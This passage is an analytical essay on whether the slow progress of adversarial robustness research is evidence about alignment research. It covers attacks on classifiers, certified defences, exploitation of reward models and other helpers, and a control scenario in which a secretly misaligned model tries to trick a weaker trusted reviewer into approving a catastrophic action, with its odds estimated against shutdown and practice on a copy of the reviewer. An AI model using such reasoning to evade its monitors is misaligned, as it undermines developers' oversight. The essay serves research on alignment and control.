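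Robust accuracy is a graded signal, and since 2020 it has been fairly reliable for conventional defences. With 10,000 test pictures and a true accuracy of 70%, chance typically moves the measured figure by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so researchers can detect a gain of 2 points. Before 2020 the errors were much larger. AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of 13 of 49 models by more than 10 points, which is more than the CIFAR-10 record has gained since. Even when the score is reliable, researchers can't learn from it what to change next.

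*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, so researchers largely agree on the test, but they agree less about what it is for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons to study defences, including stopping real attackers and measuring how far machines still are from human perception. A defence that only slows attackers down might do nothing for the second of these aims. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned the RobustBench leaderboard. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper about coding agents, argues more generally that any test is only a proxy for what people want, and that it becomes a worse proxy as developers optimise for it.

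| Meaning of "checkable" | Robustness of image classifiers | Machine-checked mathematics | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can expose errors | Yes, often within days | Yes | Partly, because the worst failures are unsafe to provoke |
| People can confirm success | Only for certified models, which are less accurate | Yes | Not for the overall goal |
| Attempts yield a graded signal | Yes, but unreliable before 2020 | Little | Only for indirect tests |
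| Researchers agree on the goal | On the test, less on its purpose | Yes, once they have a formal statement | Partly |

### Did better testing speed up progress?

The main argument for the verifiability explanation is that robustness could be checked in principle but wasn't checked reliably. Before 2020, researchers often tested their own defences badly and reviewers missed the errors. On this view, progress was slow because the field's checks didn't work, as the explanation predicts.

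If so, progress should have sped up when the checks improved. Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020 to identify the most successful ideas and so accelerate progress. But progress slowed. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini plotted the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 as measured by AutoAttack. The scores rose roughly in a straight line until 2020, on a trend that would have reached about 90% by 2024. Carlini said the field had "plateaued" instead.

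"Plateaued" is a little too strong, because RobustBench's record rose by almost 8 points between 2020 and 2024. But it rose much more slowly than before, however one measures the gain. Percentage points become harder to gain as accuracy approaches its ceiling, so the table also uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is robust accuracy. The last row replaces p with p/0.9, which treats 90% as the highest possible score.

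| Scale | Average gain per year, 2018 to 2020 | Average gain per year, 2020 to 2024 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10.9 | 2.0 | 5.6 times |
| Log-odds | 0.45 | 0.09 | 4.8 times |
| Log-odds with a 90% ceiling | 0.52 | 0.13 | 4.1 times |

These gains are based on the leaderboard's best known accuracies, which include the results of later, stronger attacks, so the broken defences of the early years do not inflate the first column. A shortage of researchers probably doesn't explain the slowdown either. Most of the papers on Carlini's list came out after 2019, although many were about other topics.

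Apart from the possibility that the easiest gains came first, the comparison has two weaknesses. One is that researchers had been checking adversarial training's results fairly well since 2018, so the quality of checking for this method did not change sharply in 2020. The slowdown therefore shows only that exposing rival defenses with false robustness claims did not make adversarial training improve faster.

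The other weakness is that the standard test works best on conventional defences. A new kind of defence may still need a tailored attack, and reviewers accepted Sabre as late as 2024. Checking may have become easy only for variants of adversarial training, which could have encouraged researchers to work on those instead of looking for something better. If so, the difficulty of checking still partly explains slow progress on new ideas, even though easier tests did not speed up work on the established method.

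Carlini ran into a related limit in 2020, when he broke thirteen defences but admitted he still couldn't say whether defences were improving. Testing them one by one had shown which ones failed, but not whether the field was getting closer to one that worked.

### Certificates confirm success, at a price

Certified robustness is the part of the field where researchers can confirm success, because a certificate rules out every attack within the budget. If being unable to confirm success were the only thing slowing robustness research, certified robustness should have progressed quickly.

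Some certificates now take little computation. The networks that Brau and colleagues describe have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, so one run is enough to produce a guarantee. But the guarantees remain weak. According to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.1% for changes of length up to 0.141. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, a change of that length moves each value by about 0.65 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the usual limit is 8.

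Later in 2019, other researchers improved on the randomised smoothing of Cohen and colleagues by adding adversarial training. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 37% to 45% at a radius of 1 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). The gain came quickly, but 45% and 28% are still low. The 2026 paper's method beats the standard benchmark's methods on ImageNet, except those that use diffusion models.

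More training data also improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%, but they doubt that researchers can keep enlarging it indefinitely.

Part of the trouble is that researchers have to build networks to suit the certificate. In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still used a seven-layer network in its experiments, including those at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The best uncertified models have about ten times as many layers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains certifiable networks to learn from robust but uncertified ones, so even in certified models, some of the improvement comes from models whose robustness nobody can confirm.

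A certificate guarantees only that a model's answer is stable, so a confidently wrong model may have a certificate for its wrong answer, though certified accuracy counts only correct answers. Certifying programs can also have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe one that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

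Researchers can also certify that a model is robust without knowing which idea made it so. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, retrained four published methods in its own software to make sure that its reported gains didn't come from a difference in code.

Certified robustness is therefore evidence that being able to confirm results isn't enough to make a field progress quickly. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if researchers could easily confirm the robustness of any network, because they have never been able to do that.

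### The contrast with machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can confirm success without giving anything up. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included faster ways to multiply large integers, which broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that certain problems about satisfying many constraints at once are extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it one of the most famous open questions in theoretical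 computer science. Rumours of the proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own.

Hardly anyone understood the Unique Games proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But the proof came with a Lean certificate, so people could accept the theorem at once and work out later why it was true. With a new defence for image classifiers, they would have had to wait for experts to attack it, and they would still have been unsure if the attacks failed.

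Mathematics offers less of a graded signal than robustness research does. An unfinished proof has no accuracy score, and one false step can make a long proof worthless. Developers can still get a graded signal when they train a model, by counting how many problems it solves. If graded scores mattered most, robustness should have progressed faster than mathematics. This suggests that being able to confirm a result matters more, at least when AI systems can make many attempts.

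The comparison is imperfect, mainly because mathematicians could check proofs long before 2026. The Unique Games Conjecture, for example, stayed open for years even though experts could have checked a correct proof. The main change was that AI systems got better at finding proofs, while proof checkers made those proofs easier to trust. Robustness research has not had a comparable test, because nobody has reported using the same systems on image classifiers at that scale.

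Not every new result had a machine-checked proof, either. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, marks which ones came with a Lean version and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Automatic confirmation therefore can't have been essential to finding all the results.

There is also a selection effect, because OpenAI could choose from thousands of open problems and publish the ones it solved. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying, about an earlier set of proofs, that the company had tried other major problems without success. Robustness researchers have kept returning to the same benchmark, so their failures are easy to see.

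The tasks differ as well. An AI system can try another proof without training a new model, but testing a new way to train a robust classifier usually requires a long training run. Mathematical statements are also more precise than a criterion like "this still looks like a cat". Even in mathematics, people have to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. Popular AI (2026) noted this in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, after OpenAI said that its AI had disproved another famous conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. Alignment researchers would have to make the same check for a goal that nobody has yet managed to state formally.

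### Exposing errors is not enough

A test that confirms success lets researchers stop searching and build on the result, while a test that exposes an error rules out one idea and leaves them to find a better one. Confirmation becomes more important as results accumulate. If a conclusion depends on ten results that each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Mathematicians can combine hundreds of theorems because they can be nearly certain of each one.

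How much the record counts against the strong verifiability explanation depends on what its defenders mean by "hard to check". If they mean that alignment researchers can't easily expose errors, robustness research is good evidence against them, because its researchers could easily expose errors and still made slow progress. If they mean that alignment researchers can't confirm success, most robustness research is a poor test, because it had the same problem. Certified robustness is a better test, but it counts only modestly against the strong form, because researchers had to accept much less capable models to get certificates.

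The record gives more support to the weak form of the explanation. Poor checks let researchers waste work on broken defences, and standard tests have since made the leaderboard much more trustworthy. Schwinn and colleagues want research on the robustness of language models to use simpler problems with verifiable goals, and they expect this to make progress more reliable. The record on images supports that expectation but gives little reason to think progress would also become fast.

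Many current alignment tests resemble attacks on classifiers. Testers search for dishonest or dangerous behaviour, and finding none may mean only that they didn't search well enough. Better tests would catch more bad ideas before anyone relied on them. Judging by robustness research, alignment researchers could have such tests for years and still not know how to build a model that passes them.

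## How far can one field speak for alignment research?

We can learn about alignment from the slow progress on robustness only if the two problems are alike or one depends on the other. Some researchers see robustness as a small version of alignment, and others see it as a necessary part of alignment. Critics argue that alignment can succeed despite many of the failures that researchers working on image classifiers were trying to eliminate.

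### A small version of alignment

In 2024 Stanislav Fort, a machine learning researcher, argued that adversarial robustness and alignment have the same form. People recognise a tortoise easily but can't write down the rule they use, so developers train a machine on labelled pictures instead. Its labels then match people's on almost every picture, including noisy ones. The remaining mismatches are too rare to find by chance but easy to find by searching. People can't write down their values either, and developers convey those to AI systems in similarly indirect ways. Fort therefore expected similar hidden mismatches in values, which a fixed set of test questions would miss.

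Fort considered vision the easier problem because it is narrower and has established benchmarks. If he was right, a decade of slow progress on it is a bad sign for alignment. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, gives a general reason for starting with an easier subproblem. Researchers who solve it have made progress, and those who get stuck would probably have got stuck on the full problem. But this reasoning applies only if the easier problem is part of the harder one. Fort thought researchers would have to make vision systems resist attacks before they could solve alignment. That isn't obvious, because an AI system could have the same goals as people and still mistake a doctored photograph of a cat for guacamole.

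Fort also believed that a serious effort could make some progress on the vision problem fairly quickly, and had designed a defence with Balaji Lakshminarayanan. The defence gives a classifier several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several of the classifier's layers. It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one overconfident layer from determining the answer.

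Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the public version of this defence on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 62% under AutoAttack. They then searched for adversarial examples on a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices and running the search for longer. The resulting images reduced the original defence's accuracy to 11%. They tested only 100 images, and they could not test larger versions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had combined with adversarial training but not released.

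The defence had seemed promising partly because its errors resembled human ones. When an attacker altered a blank image to make the classifier more likely to label it "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they do with many robust models. Zhang and colleagues showed that a classifier can produce such features and still have very little robustness. Alignment researchers who look for human-like concepts inside a model should be similarly careful about what they infer from finding them.

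The attackers also made a mistake. In an earlier version of their report, the attack allowed changes of up to ten times the perturbation budget. Fort found the error, and the corrected attack still broke the defence. This fits the field's usual pattern, but we can't infer from it whether alignment has the same form as vision.

### Alignment methods that need robust models

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many alignment methods rely on helper models which the main system might exploit. This argument doesn't require adversarial robustness and alignment to be similar problems. In training from human feedback, for example, the helper is a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score the main system's answers. Training then changes the main system to raise its score. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training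 will tend to find them, much as an attacker finds a picture that a classifier gets wrong.

The danger depends on whether the main system is able to exploit the helper and whether anything rewards it for doing so. FAR AI gave its own subjective ratings for five approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A helper scores the main system's outputs during training | High |
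| Scalable oversight | AI helpers assist people in judging work they could not judge alone | High |
| Iterated amplification | Copies of a model trained to imitate people work together, and a new model learns from the result | Medium |
| Imitation learning | The main system copies human demonstrations | Low to medium |
| Auditing | A helper tests or inspects the main system but does not train it | Low to medium |

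FAR AI's experiments with Go suggest that more capable helpers may still be easy to fool. Its researchers trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any person. It still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the roughly 2,000 it needs for superhuman play.

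In March 2023 FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. These are one group's judgements, and they predate the recent gains in protecting language models.

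If FAR AI is right, robustness is a bottleneck for alignment research as well as a field to compare it with. Researchers can't finish a method without a part it needs, even if they have plenty of money and can easily check the other parts. The argument is therefore strongest for approaches near the top of the table and much weaker for those near the bottom.

### When single failures are cheap

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on the control of untrusted AI systems, disagreed that training from human feedback needs a robust reward model. Developers can keep collecting ratings during training. If the system being trained starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model, people will see the bad answers and rate them low, and training the reward model on those ratings corrects the flaw. The reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answer the system currently gives, whereas a robust image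 classifier has to be right about every picture within the budget.

On this view, poor robustness makes training more expensive because people have to rate more answers. The added cost depends on how well each correction generalises. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 flaws and each correction takes 50 ratings. If each correction fixes only one flaw, the developer needs 50,000 ratings. If each also fixes half of the remaining flaws, ten corrections, or 500 ratings, are enough. Greenblatt pointed out that larger models have needed fewer ratings to learn a task, which suggests the cost should stay manageable.

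A defender of FAR AI's view can reply that adversarial training also corrects errors one after another, yet image classifiers still fail after a great deal of it. The main system might also find new flaws faster than people can rate its answers, particularly once it does work that people struggle to judge. If people are fooled, their ratings will reinforce the bad behaviour.

Greenblatt's reply also assumes low stakes, meaning that a small number of bad decisions cannot do serious harm, so developers have time to notice mistakes and retrain. Christiano adopted this assumption to isolate an easier part of alignment and did not expect it to hold in practice.

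Buck Shlegeris, who also works on controlling untrusted systems, agrees that robustness matters little when the stakes are low but thinks it matters when one failure could be disastrous. For example, a developer might use a weaker, trusted model to review the actions of a more powerful one. If the powerful model is secretly working against the developer, it might trick the reviewer into approving a single catastrophic action. Retraining afterward would not undo the damage.

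Even then, the attacker may be in a worse position than someone attacking an image classifier. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the reviewer, and an anonymous user can try 200 times. The chance of at least one success is about 87%. Now suppose the attacker is the developer's own model, each attempt has a 50% chance of being noticed, and the developer shuts the model down when that happens. Its chance of ever succeeding is

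0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) ≈ 2%.

The advantage disappears if the model can practise on a copy of the reviewer, because it can then find an attack that works before trying it for real. Image researchers assume attackers have this kind of access, so their record is a better guide for developers who can't keep the reviewer secret than for those who can.

### Attackers and ordinary use

Carlini points out that if a determined attacker can't make a system fail, chance won't either. But a system that seldom fails without an attacker can still fail under attack, as ordinary image classifiers nearly always do. Researchers quickly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the same field has examples of both fast and slow progress.

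Even when nobody is trying to misuse the model, alignment can differ from the fast example because training can have the same effect as an attacker. A simple algorithm that only optimizes a score can find a reward model's errors without anyone intending it to.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described two extreme possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, so a single weak point can be fatal. In "Basinland", a system that starts close enough to good behaviour moves closer with further training, as a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Developers can then tolerate some errors and combine several partial solutions.

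The record of robustness research is a good guide to alignment if the world resembles Adversaria, but a poor one if it resembles Basinland. Irving said that nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and that the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy AI.

### Choosing a problem without adversarial examples

Carlini's main advice in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* was to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, meaning one that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. Building a model that never explains how to make a bomb, whatever anyone types, is probably such a problem. Carlini told alignment researchers that they were "going to lose" if they chose one. He said there were many ways to avoid this, but did not describe any.

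The year before, FAR AI had suggested some ways to limit the harm that a fooled model can do, much as an operating system limits what each program can access. It called this "fault-tolerant alignment". For example, a developer could keep an auditing tool separate from training, so that the main system can't learn by trial and error how to pass the audit. Several audits that work in different ways would be harder to fool than one, though attacks often transfer between models.

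Another suggestion is to rewind training. When people catch the main system exploiting a helper, they correct the helper and restart the main system from a copy saved before the exploit. This approach can still work if the helper fails once on each kind of attack, as long as it doesn't keep failing on the same one.

Developers can also limit how hard a system searches for high scores. Suppose a system proposes several equally good plans, and a helper scores them with random errors that follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring plan is the one whose score is too high by the most. On average, that error is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. A wider search therefore selects more strongly for the helper's mistakes, and a system that has a good model of the helper can search for those mistakes directly. But a narrower search also finds fewer of the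 unusually good plans that make a capable system useful.

Some alignment researchers would avoid building systems that aim for a high score. Such a system may search for its evaluator's errors, much as a child who wants a parent's approval may look for ways to trick the parent. A system that cared about the task itself would have no reason to do this, just as a child who wants to work hard has no reason to trick a parent. But developers would still have to instil that motive and find out whether they had succeeded.

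If researchers can define alignment in one of these ways, the slow record on images is weak evidence of how fast they will progress, and any lag would need another explanation, which might be resources or verifiability. If every adequate definition includes adversarial examples, alignment will take at least as long as robustness, even with more people or better tests elsewhere.

In a middle case, only a small part of the system has to withstand attack. FAR AI describes a self-driving car whose reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing and, because of stickers on some road signs, +3 for circling the block. The car wastes the passenger's time but doesn't crash. Never crashing is an easier requirement than never making a mistake, but it is still a worst-case requirement if someone can choose stickers that cause a crash.

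The more successfully alignment researchers follow Carlini's advice to avoid problems that contain adversarial examples, the less their field will resemble robustness research.

### One case, cited because it was slow

Even if adversarial robustness closely resembles alignment research, it is only one case. The two fields are roughly similar in size. Irving put the total work on alignment at a few thousand person-years, and the papers on Carlini's list represent very roughly 3,400 to 13,700 person-years. But fields of that size can progress at very different speeds, and a field's first decade can be a poor guide to later ones.

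FAR AI uses the example of cryptography, where for decades codebreakers defeated every new cipher they studied seriously. Someone judging the field in 1950 might reasonably have concluded that attackers would always win. But the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 lasted until 1999 and failed mainly because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still considered secure in practice when FAR AI wrote in 2023. Irving similarly argued that a few ideas can make an intractable problem manageable, and that alignment is more likely than a mature field to have such ideas left to find because researchers have approached it from so few angles.

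The choice of robustness as the example is a further problem. People cite it in arguments about alignment largely because it was slow, and someone who looks through enough fields will find a slow one. Suppose each of ten well-resourced, checkable fields has only a 20% chance of making slow progress. The chance that at least one of them is slow is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The way the field is defined also makes its progress look slower. Image classifiers have become much better at handling random noise, which is a kind of robustness, but researchers rarely count this progress because "robustness" has come to mean the part that remains unsolved.

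FAR AI, however, gives a reason to study robustness that would hold even if progress had been fast. Choosing robustness because its progress was slow therefore weakens the inference from robustness to alignment in general, but not the claim that particular alignment methods need robust helpers.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that alignment lags for exactly one main reason, and someone starts with a probability of 0.4 for resources, 0.4 for verifiability and 0.2 for inherent difficulty. If the reason is resources or verifiability, they think a field like robustness had only a 0.2 chance of being slow, since it seemed to have both advantages. If the reason is inherent difficulty, they expect a similar problem to be hard as well and put the chance at 0.8.

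Multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the chance of slow progress if that explanation is true gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.16. Dividing each by their total, 0.32, gives new probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which moves inherent difficulty from the least likely explanation to the most likely.

This calculation takes for granted that robustness is relevant to alignment. Let r be the probability that it is, and suppose that an irrelevant field has an even chance of being slow whatever the reason for alignment's lag. The chance of slow progress under each explanation becomes

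r × (chance if relevant) + (1 − r) × 0.5.

If r is 0.5, this is 0.35 for resources and for verifiability, and 0.65 for inherent difficulty. The new probabilities are about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, so inherent difficulty is no longer the favourite. Other values of r give:

| Chance that robustness is relevant | Resources | Verifiability | Inherent difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
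| 75% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Choosing a field because it was slow can weaken the update even more. Suppose someone searched ten equally relevant fields and reported only that at least one was slow. With the original chances of 0.2 and 0.8 for each field, that report would have an 89% chance of being true under resources or verifiability and a nearly 100% chance under inherent difficulty. The probabilities would barely move, to 0.39 each for resources and verifiability and 0.22 for inherent difficulty.

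The result also depends on how far robustness research had the two advantages. It never had the budgets of capabilities research, so a defender of the resource explanation might put the chance of slow progress at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The probabilities then become 0.4 for resources, 0.2 for verifiability and 0.4 for inherent difficulty, even if robustness is certainly relevant. A defender of the verifiability explanation can make the same adjustment, because researchers could rarely confirm that a defence worked. With both changes, each explanation has a probability of one third.
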